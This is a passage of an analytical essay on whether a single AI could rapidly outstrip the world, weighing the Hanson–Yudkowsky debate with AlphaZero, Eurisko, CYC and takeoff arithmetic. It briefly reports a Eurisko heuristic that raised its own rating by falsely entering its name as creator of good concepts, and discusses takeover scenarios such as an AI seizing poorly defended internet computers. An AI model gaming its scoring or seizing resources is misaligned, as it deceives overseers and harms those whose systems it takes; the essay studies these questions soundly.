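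Knoche estimates that a twelve-year-old has taken in about 15 times as much information through their eyes as the training text of a leading open model contains. Most known ways to learn from fewer examples also use more computation on each example. He therefore expects training an AI with general human abilities to take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer graphics card can provide.

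Byrnes replied that his estimate depends mainly on how much computation the brain does, much less on how few examples it needs. He added that more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain is probably visual, yet people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. This is a good reply to the argument from sensory data, but it doesn't affect the argument from the brain's size. He also said that no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive a real car in thirty hours. Knoche thought there was perhaps a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

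Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* offers one concrete candidate for a single change that would make AI learn more like people. It suggests that brains generalise well because they are enormous relative to the data they learn from, and proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets with a very high learning rate. Gwern expects this to save both data and compute. If it worked, researchers would not need to understand the cortex first.

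### What happened in Go and chess

AI has already produced a general method that overtook centuries of accumulated human knowledge in days, although only in board games. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, after learning partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and the rules. Within 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and in three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that it then beat that version 100 games to nil.

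In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero.

1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore the most promising continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would.
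3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. The rules determine the score, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final score more accurately, which makes the next search better.

The loop improves only the content, because the designers fixed the architecture and the training rule in advance. It is a one-step case in the sense that they supplied one good method and the program then improved by practising.

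| Game | Training time to overtake an earlier champion program | 100-game match after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Less than 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against a three-day AlphaGo Zero |

These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, so four hours of chess took 20,000 chip-hours. The games also suited the method unusually well. Their rules never change, so the program could work out exactly what each move would do. It needed only computing power to play millions of games, and every game ended with an unambiguous score. Running a company or developing a drug has none of these advantages, since each attempt takes months or years and people may disagree about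 how well it went. The method was general, but DeepMind had to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, because a copy trained on chess could not play shogi.

AlphaGo Zero was also less of a leap than it appears. DeepMind (2017) published a chart of Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, was rated about 1,900, and successive versions of AlphaGo reached about 3,100, 3,700 and 4,800. AlphaGo Zero came at the end of this two-year series and reached just over 5,000 after 40 days of training, so doing without human knowledge added a couple of hundred points. The largest step, about 1,200 points, was from Crazy Stone to the first AlphaGo, which still learned from human games, and the step from 3,700 to 4,800 was nearly as large.

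Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an analogy for an AI that has to reach human level by itself and then passes it easily. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that going from skilled to strongly superhuman Go would probably take 30 to 300 times more compute. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a developer already training at that scale would need two and a half to four years to get that much more, but a developer that had been using ten chips could rent 3,000. How fast an AI could pass human level therefore depends heavily on whether Byrnes is right about how much compute it would need.

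### Whether a weaker version comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a general reason to doubt sudden jumps. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will probably build it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, which would leave the more intelligent one with much less of an advantage. Christiano therefore predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

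Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that weaker AI might not transform the economy first, because regulations and slow institutions would keep it out of many industries. He also expected AI to improve catastrophically fast beyond some threshold. He was confident only that an AI well above John von Neumann's level would be past it, but he thought the threshold might be lower. His 2013 example of a nuclear reactor has a similar threshold, because a reaction slightly below it dies out instead of providing slightly less power. But Yudkowsky's threshold concerns an AI that improves itself, and the one-step version requires the first insight to carry the AI past every such threshold at once.

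Greenblatt applied Christiano's argument to Byrnes's view. He argued that a new algorithm would probably work badly at first, and that developers would combine it with language models and run it on enormous computers. Someone would use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers needed many years to build one.

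Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help, because a system trained to imitate learns to repeat a puzzling remark, whereas a person would ask what it means. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that if this comparison holds, language models would take over a large share of human work before the new algorithm arrived, which doesn't look much like the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

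Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that are useful separately. If there were twenty, researchers who had found some of them would have a weaker AI and still face a lot of work. Someone else replied that a steam engine also developed gradually, but if you copy a finished one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece. The commenter who had made the evolutionary argument accepted that one part might provide most of the value.

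Christiano argues convincingly that a weaker version would exist, but he doesn't establish how long it would come before the stronger one. If Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 person-years is right, a hundred researchers could close the gap in less than four months. Progress would then be continuous in principle, but most of the world would see little of it.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for historical cases in which a technology improved abruptly. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 6,000 years, according to an early Discover article on the project. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*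 covers 38 trends, 15 of which had at least one jump of more than a century, though not all of these were clear breaks from the past trend.

Some famous inventions produced no large jump in progress. AI Impacts found that penicillin didn't bring ten years' worth of sudden progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. By contrast, the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic jumped by more than ten years' progress at least seven times.

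These cases show that big jumps happen, but they are a poor guide to how often. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) calls the collection a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar technologies. Many of the jumps also involve a single measure, such as the size of warships, while an insight into thinking would have to improve a very wide range of abilities.

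Measuring jumps in years also makes the comparison with AI misleading. In a field that improves by 1 per cent a year, a century of progress is only a 2.7-fold gain. If AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a 1,000-fold insight would be worth little more than six years of progress, too small to count even as a moderate jump in this collection. A technology can therefore have a smooth record by this measure and still be capable of the jump that Hanson's scenario needs.

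### How rare a large enough insight would be

A simple model shows how much more demanding the one-step version is. Suppose the chance that an insight gives more than an *x*-fold gain follows a power law:

*P*(gain > *x*) = *x*<sup>−*a*</sup>

The exponent *a* determines how quickly insights become rarer as the gains they give increase. When *a* is 1, one insight in ten gives at least a 10-fold gain and one in a thousand gives at least a 1,000-fold gain. When *a* is 2, the figures are one in a hundred and one in a million. The table shows what to expect from 100 independent insights. It includes the chance of finding at least three 10-fold insights, because three would give a 1,000-fold gain if their effects multiplied.

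| Exponent *a* | Expected number of 10-fold insights | Chance of at least three 10-fold insights | Chance of at least one 1,000-fold insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 62% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% | 0.01% |

The repeated version can therefore work in a field where the one-step version has almost no chance. When *a* is 2, three 10-fold insights are unlikely but about 800 times more likely than a single 1,000-fold one. The model overstates the repeated version's chances, because gains often overlap and three 10-fold insights might together give much less than 1,000-fold. The AI would also have to find all three quickly, and there are plenty of 10-fold insights to spare only when *a* is 1, not when it is 2.

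Nobody knows the right value of *a* for AI, or whether a power law fits at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies often find 1.2-fold gains and occasionally find 10-fold ones. If half of all insights gave more than a 1.2-fold gain, *a* would be 3.8, and only about one insight in 6,000 would reach 10-fold. His remark therefore suggests that large insights are more common than we would expect from the small ones.

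The transformer is the largest measured example. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 350-fold at the scale of 2023, within a factor of three of 1,000, but at less than 8-fold in their small experiments. A small team working on a few machines would therefore need an insight more than a hundred times as powerful as the transformer was in those experiments. Byrnes would reply that measurements of language models are irrelevant to a very different learning algorithm. If he is right, the history of AI provides no useful estimate of *a*, and the case for a 1,000-fold insight depends almost entirely on evidence from the brain.

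## Learning everything the world knows

Hanson's AI starts with almost no content, however good its architecture. The fifth condition is that its better thinking produces knowledge so quickly that after a few weeks it knows more than everyone else put together. Whether that is possible depends on how much the world knows, how much of it an AI can learn by reading, and how fast it can find out the rest.

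### The stock of knowledge and the rate of learning

Suppose, for illustration, that the world's stock of knowledge equals 50 years of learning at its present rate. To learn all of it in four weeks without using existing records, an AI would have to learn 50 × 52/4 = 650 times as fast as the rest of the world. But if it could read 99 per cent of the stock in existing records, and reading took no time, only half a year's worth would be left, and it would need to learn only 6.5 times as fast as the world.

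| Share of the stock the AI can read | Speed needed to finish in 4 weeks | Speed needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 times the world's | 50 times |
| 90% | 65 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 6.5 times | 0.5 times |
| 99.9% | 0.65 times | 0.05 times |

These figures ignore what the world learns in the meantime. Including it would raise them by at most 2 per cent if the AI could read the same share of it. The 50-year figure is a reasonable guess. If output has grown by 2 per cent a year for a very long time, all past output adds up to 50 years of present output, and if it has grown by 4 per cent, the total is about 25 years. The share that an AI can read, which nobody has measured, matters far more, because raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the required speed tenfold.

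Treating knowledge as a single quantity also makes the AI's task look too easy. It could exceed the world's total by proving an enormous number of theorems without knowing how to run a port. Hanson's AI has to beat the world at learning what is useful for functioning in it, so a surplus in one field doesn't make up for ignorance in another. Its rivals' AIs can also usually read whatever it can. Reading can bring it level with them, but to get ahead it has to learn more from the same texts or discover things nobody has written down.

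### What Eurisko did

Hanson bases part of his case for content on Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

Lenat designed Eurisko after an earlier program, AM, stopped producing many good ideas. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. By changing and combining concepts, it arrived at numbers, arithmetic and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good ideas fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent, and AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Its heuristics suited sets, and it had no way to develop new ones for numbers.

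Eurisko could treat its own heuristics as concepts and modify them in the same way. At first this produced almost nothing useful, and Lenat explains why in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*. AM's concepts were a few lines of code in a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a blind edit often produced another meaningful concept. A heuristic could fill more than a page, and blind edits ruined it. Over several years, Lenat broke the heuristics into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The edits then began to produce useful results.

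Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand. Eurisko then simulated some 10,000 battles over 1,300 hours of computing, compared the winning fleets with the losing ones and turned the differences into new design rules. At the national tournament in 1981, most players brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won easily. It won again the next year under new rules, and the organisers told Lenat they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won a third time.

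Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 per cent, because he looked through its results every morning, removed bad rules and rewarded promising ones. He had hoped that Eurisko would rewrite the code that controlled it, but this always led to bugs. Johnson also describes a heuristic that did nothing useful but whose rating kept rising because it searched for highly rated concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

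### Lenat's conclusion and CYC

Lenat, who created Yudkowsky's favourite architecture, decided that his programs stopped learning mainly because they knew too little. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued that most learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows: "The more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn." He estimated that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old roughly a billion. *Debating Yudkowsky* includes Lenat's conclusion among Hanson's reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare.

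If Lenat was right, an AI that starts out almost empty has a serious handicap. But his principle also allows for explosive learning. If the rate of learning is proportional to what the learner already knows, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. Going from ten thousand things to a billion takes about 17 doublings. To do that in four weeks, the AI would have to double its knowledge every 1.7 days. Lenat's principle doesn't determine how long a doubling takes, and a better architecture might make it much shorter.

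Eurisko's history also supports Hanson less than it seems to. The program started making progress again in the early 1980s because Lenat changed how it represented heuristics, a change closer to architecture than to content. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, likewise concluded from Eurisko that the form in which a discovery program writes its ideas has to match their meaning closely.

In 1984 Lenat acted on his own conclusion by starting CYC, a project in which people would write down, as statements of logic, the common knowledge that a newspaper writer assumes every reader has. Once the program had enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading on its own. By 1989 CYC had about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to have 50 million by the end of 1994, when it would start to learn mostly on its own, and he jokingly predicted that machines would learn on 1 September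 1994.

That never happened. *Obituary for Cyc* (Yuxi Liu, 2025) reports that after 40 years CYC had about 30 million assertions, which cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year. At that rate, reaching a six-year-old's billion would take about 67,000 person-years. CYC found some commercial uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, and the system was meant to explain each choice. But Liu found no evidence that CYC had general intelligence, and added that its owner's secrecy made matters worse.

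In 2011 Hanson conceded that CYC still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat had sought the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky had attacked the format in 2008. He proposed replacing every English word inside a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he argued that CYC would be left with a few simple mathematical objects and nothing about the real world, because the rest of the meaning was in the minds of the people reading it.

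Yudkowsky was right about CYC, but its failure doesn't show that content is unimportant. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) fully agreed with Lenat that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world. The hard part was getting that knowledge into the system.

### Whom language models vindicate

Language models got their knowledge of the world from ordinary human writing. In 2008 Hanson thought AIs would be able to use CYC well before they could use such writing, and he expected serious AI projects to import CYC's knowledge. One of his readers asked whether an AI might ignore CYC and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, which is more or less what developers did.

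Language models partly support both men's views. Their breadth is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But training them took a large part of everything people have written, and a vast amount of computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

In 2023 a reader of the debate scored the predictions that people could already check. The table gives the main verdicts and objections from the scorer or other readers.

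| Issue | Scored for | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Whether CYC was a promising approach | Yudkowsky | CYC still had customers |
| Whether AIs could easily share what they had learned | Hanson | Developers mostly train new models from scratch |
| Whether one AI's better algorithms would help others | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant improvements an AI makes to itself |
| Whether progress would need vast computing power | Hanson | Today's research papers might have helped people in 2008 more than today's chips |
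| Whether AI would need the knowledge people had built up | Neither | Language models depend heavily on human writing, which favours Hanson |
| Whether progress would come from a few big insights | Neither | The debate was too vague to settle it |

The scorer put Hanson slightly ahead, but said that giving CYC more weight might produce a tie. Some readers disagreed strongly. One thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering. The verdict on sharing knowledge is also less certain than it looks. Developers can average the weights of two networks and keep what both have learned, but usually only if the networks began from the same partly trained model. Otherwise, one model usually learns from another by training on its output.

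Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, as evidence. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make fast progress without much content. That is fair, and language models are a better test because they work across so many subjects. They support Hanson's view that content is important, but they also show that machines can take in content far more easily than he expected, which makes the scenario's fifth condition easier to meet.

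How much easier this is depends on how long the reading takes. Training runs for the largest models often last months, so an AI that started from nothing might need more than four weeks just to absorb the written record. A new architecture could cut that time. Cunningham and colleagues cite conflicting research on whether a shortage of good data will hold AI back. Some economists and AI researchers think it could, while Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data. If so, a large insight might let an AI learn much more from the same written record, though it still couldn't learn the results of experiments that nobody has run.

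### Four kinds of knowledge

What an AI can learn in a few weeks depends on what limits each kind of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What limits learning | What much faster thinking would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written records | The contents of a chemistry textbook | Access, and the cost of training | Help greatly, if the AI also learns more from each page |
| Proof and computation | Whether an equation always has a smooth solution | Ideas and computing power | Help enormously |
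| Physical experiment | Whether a drug prolongs life | Time, materials and equipment | Reduce the number of experiments, but not the time each one takes |
| Tacit or local knowledge | How to use a welding torch, or which supplier is reliable this month | Practice, presence and other people's cooperation | Help little without access |

The boundaries between the rows move, because a video can record part of a welder's skill and a good simulation can replace some experiments. But the bottom two rows contain much of what a firm or a government needs to know, and a mind that thinks a thousand times faster may spend most of its time waiting when it tries to learn those things.

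### Eighty-eight hours of mathematics

Mathematics is the most favourable case for the scenario, because a mathematician can in principle work out everything from definitions. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

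OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how its researchers organised the work.

1. On 1 September they set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet.
2. They gave some groups the versions of the problem that would rule out a singularity, and other groups the versions that would establish one.
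3. About 100 agents solved a related problem in some 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction.
4. The researchers then moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used another AI tool to pass the best ideas from group to group.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the start. Another model needed 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

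If all 10,000 agents had worked the entire time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, enough to fill roughly a million books. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

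The agents learned very fast, but Quanta Magazine reports that their proof relied heavily on earlier work by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that develops a singularity, but the outside force in their version was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. The agents found out how to make it smooth. It is also unclear whether the agents benefited from unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been using OpenAI's models on similar problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

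So this resembles the version of the illustration in which the AI reads most of what it needs and discovers only the rest. The 88 hours also isn't a typical time for solving a problem of this difficulty, because the researchers selected for success as they went along by shifting agents to whichever problem looked most promising.

People also learn about the equations from the proof, but very little about actual fluids. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas a real one consists of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. More proofs of this kind would not show how a new lubricant behaves in an engine, because someone has to make the lubricant and test it to find out.

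### Knowledge that waits on the world

Lenat described the same limit in 1983. He thought a discovery program was promising only in a field where it could carry out experiments or simulate them. But a simulator contains only what people have put into it. A program using a simulator based on Newton's physics, he wrote, might discover Newton's laws or an equivalent form of them, but not Einstein's. Traveller's rulebook defined everything that could happen in the game, so Eurisko could learn everything that mattered from simulated battles.

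Better thinking can still greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of a million possible explanations is true, and each experiment answers yes or no. Testing the explanations one at a time takes half a million experiments on average. A perfect experimenter would need only 20, because each test would rule out half of the remaining explanations. That is 25,000 times fewer, but no amount of thought can reliably bring the number below 20. If each test takes six months and has to be chosen based on the last result, finding the answer takes ten years. It takes only six months if the AI can design all the tests in advance and has enough equipment to run them at once.

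After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky questioned whether such limits would hold an AI back for long. The program learned in days what people had taken centuries to learn about Go, so human learning may be slow mostly because of human minds rather than a lack of data. He could well be right that people learn much less from their observations than they could. But a program can play Go as fast as its computer allows, while an AI would still have to wait five years for the full results of a five-year drug trial.

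Even research done entirely on computers can involve a lot of waiting, as it did in Safdar and Saadeldin's architecture search. In biology and engineering, deliveries, safety rules, breakdowns and the time cells take to grow add further delays.

Having to learn faster than the whole world makes this much harder. In the illustration, an AI that can read 99 per cent of the stock must learn new things 6.5 times as fast as everyone else combined. Suppose it learns ten times as much from each experiment as people do. In a field where experiments limit the rate of learning, it would still need laboratory capacity equal to about two-thirds of the world's. An AI in a basement has none, and it could hardly rent that much in a few weeks.

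Tacit and local knowledge are hard to acquire for a different reason. People learn to calm a crying baby or run a large team mostly by doing it, and much of what a business knows about its customers is out of date within months. Hanson argued that innovations come from a great variety of users and builders, so having more of them helps. A company whose AI works in thousands of offices could collect such knowledge from its customers continuously. That suits a large firm with a popular product much better than the small secret project in Hanson's scenario.

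An AI might not need all of this. It could hire people who have the local knowledge, or buy it from firms, as any newcomer to an industry does. It might then gain great power while knowing less than the rest of the world. That would still be dangerous, but less extreme than the outcome Hanson described.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same gap in the economics of AI progress. They distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect what the rest of the economy can produce. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so an AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

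Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold, its growth rate doubles. Whether broad capabilities also improve faster depends on how much they gain from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. If that gain stays the same, their growth rate doubles too. If it halves over the same tenfold rise, the two effects cancel and broad capabilities improve at a constant pace. If it falls to a fifth, their growth rate drops by 60 per cent even though the algorithms are improving twice as fast.

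In the notation of elasticities, algorithms accelerate if

*E* > 1

where *E* is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic improvement caused by a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

*E* + *S* > 1

where *S* measures how the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues call *S* a superelasticity. In the example *E* is about 1.3. Halving the effect makes *S* about −0.3, so the sum is exactly 1 and broad capabilities neither speed up nor slow down.

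Cunningham and colleagues think *S* could well be negative. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling might be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms, but other practical work may depend on data that AI doesn't have. If both are true, the AI would meet the scenario's conditions about finding insights but not the one about knowledge.

They also admit that the division is too sharp. A narrow acceleration would probably include other tasks whose results are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming, and progress there might eventually spread to harder ones. The Navier–Stokes result fits this uneven pattern. An AI that learned in the same way would probably master fields roughly in order of how quickly it could get clear answers, getting through parts of mathematics in days while still waiting for the results of its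 first drug trial.

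## Staying ahead of everyone else, and the danger of such a lead

The sixth condition is that the AI keeps its lead, even though the other teams share their results with one another. An AI that met the first five conditions could still gain nothing lasting if its rivals had the same insight a month later.

A leader that keeps its results secret gains from its rivals' openness, because it can read what they publish without sharing its own work. Suppose a company produces a fifth of the field's progress and keeps each result secret for a year, while everyone else publishes immediately. It knows everything its rivals know plus its own last year of work, so it is ahead by a fifth of a year's progress, or about two and a half months. In this simple model, the lead can't exceed the time results stay secret, but it would approach that full year if the company's AI improved until it produced nearly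 all the field's progress.

### How leads shrink and grow

In 2008, Hanson listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor would be than the second best. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he expects that gap to narrow as the number of competitors grows. Shared standards also narrow it, because they make leaked information easier to use. Trade narrows it when firms buy their inputs from one another, because a winner's suppliers gain too. Unequal resources widen the gap, as do victories that help a firm win again and prizes worth much more than the resources needed to seize and defend them. Yudkowsky's example of such a prize was all the poorly defended computers on the internet. An AI that was briefly more skilled than its competitors could take them over and might then defend them against other AIs, which would give it a lasting lead in compute.

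AI companies currently imitate each other very effectively. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company completes promising research and jumps ahead with a new model, then other companies work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. If the leader sells access to its model, competitors can also train their own models on its answers. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has long complained about this. Leads can also be short without any copying. The same article says the Chinese company Z.ai released a model much like Anthropic's Opus within a week, and doesn't suggest that Z.ai had borrowed from it.

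People also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and spies may steal the rest. In an interview with Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI companies tell him the Chinese Communist Party has probably already infiltrated those companies and could take anything it really wanted. His account is second-hand, but a company hoping to keep a world-changing secret would have to assume something similar.

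An architectural insight might be unusually easy to steal. The main idea of the transformer fits in a sentence, whereas a lead that depends on thousands of small refinements is hard to copy because a defector would have to remember them all. So if progress comes from a few large insights, each one can put a team further ahead, but a thief also has less to take. The leader would be best protected if nobody else knew it had found anything worth stealing.

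AI developers with far more compute have so far led by only months, even though more compute should widen a lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes the best freely downloadable models as consistently about six months behind the best closed ones, a much smaller gap than many experts expected. Followers can spend less than leaders because they know what works and don't have to pay for the failed experiments.

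### Whether AIs can share improvements

Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share improvements. In December 2008 he imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it. Even if they ran the same source code, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Different architectures would make sharing much harder, and an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built differently. He granted that a few general algorithms might be worth selling, but the buyers would have to understand AI theory, and he thought a fast takeoff would begin before many such AIs existed.

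Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology first appears in many styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. For example, people once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. He argued that after a standard emerges, those who stick with odd designs end up on the margins, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can pool their improvements.

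The field has since developed as Hanson expected. Nearly all language models use the same basic design, the transformer, and can learn from one another's output, so they don't need the special common language that Yudkowsky described. However, if an AI radically restructured itself, its rivals could copy less from it, but it would lose the use of software and chips that engineers have spent years adapting to transformers.

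The need to restructure a system around each new insight protects a leader less than it seems to. Rivals who hear about an insight may take months to train a system that embodies it. But if the insight makes the leader's next rebuild much faster, it should do the same for rivals who adopt it. Rivals who learn of each insight a month late should therefore stay roughly a month behind.

### What happened with farming and industry

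Hanson argues from history that latecomers have fared better in later transitions. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. But people who came second to farming or industry still made big gains, according to *Debating Yudkowsky*. Hanson attributes this mainly to information leaking much more easily than before, partly because of shared standards. The transitions to farming and industry were also slow. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he says the first took a few millennia and the second a few centuries.

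Yudkowsky didn't count farming or industry as world takeovers and thought the other two were better precedents for AI. A reader of Overcoming Bias made the same point with an imaginary debate in a tribe of *Homo erectus*. One member thinks a single tribe could evolve new mental abilities and wipe out the rest. A sceptic replies that all the tribes will surely evolve into modern humans together. The reader admitted that AI development in a connected industrial world might be different.

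Another reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that the answer depends on who counts as a competitor. Europe more or less took over the world by inventing industry, but no individual blacksmith did. If AI companies are like blacksmiths, some will get rich but none will rule the world. If they are like countries, a few might dominate together, and if they are like continents, one might win outright. This is a good objection, because latecomers can gain in the long run and still spend generations under someone else's control.

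The precedent also depends on how quickly people can copy an advance relative to the speed of the transition. Industry took decades to spread to other countries, but the whole transition took centuries. In Hanson's scenario the transition takes weeks, while training a large model can still take months. Farming and industry are therefore good evidence that information leaks, but not that it will leak in time for others to catch up.

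### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is better than its follower by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

The same lead in time can therefore be trivial or overwhelming. The last column below shows how long a lead the leader would need to outweigh nine equal rivals who pool their efforts, if those efforts simply add up.

| Time for capability to double | What a 3-month lead is worth | Lead needed to outweigh nine rivals |
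|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.01-fold | 48 years |
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 3.2 years |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 9.5 months |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 3.2 months |
| 1 week | about 8,000-fold | 3 weeks |

The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson expects a transition some time in the next few centuries that will last about a decade and leave the economy doubling every few months or faster. So even on Hanson's forecast, a lead of a few months would eventually be worth far more than it is today.

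When growth accelerates, a lead of the same length becomes more valuable. In the earlier example of accelerating insights, a rival four weeks behind is at a threefold disadvantage in week 20 and an 81-fold disadvantage by week 35. But if every round takes at least four weeks, the leader is never more than one insight ahead of that rival, and its advantage never exceeds threefold. The minimum time for a rebuild therefore limits both how fast one AI can grow and how far ahead it can get.

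A steady edge in growth does much less. One of Hanson's readers imagined that the world's computing power grows by 59 per cent a year, while that of a leader with a helpful AI grows by 69 per cent. After ten years, the leader's computing power relative to everyone else's would have less than doubled. The reader accepted that this wouldn't produce an explosion in weeks, but thought the situation might become unstable if the leader could keep its insights private. Hanson replied to a similar comment that supposing only one team has an AI far smarter than any group of people already assumes the huge inequality between teams that the argument was supposed to explain.

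A lead over other AI teams is also not a lead over the world. In 2008 Hanson considered twenty successive insights that each double a system's effectiveness. Together they would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought "would still be nowhere near enough." For example, a project that spends $10 million a year is roughly a ten-millionth of a $100 trillion world economy, so a millionfold improvement would bring it to a tenth of the total. A company that spends $10 billion a year would need only a 10,000-fold improvement, or about 13 doublings, to match the whole economy. Large AI companies therefore start much closer to that point than a small team in a basement would.

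### The gaps at the end of 2026

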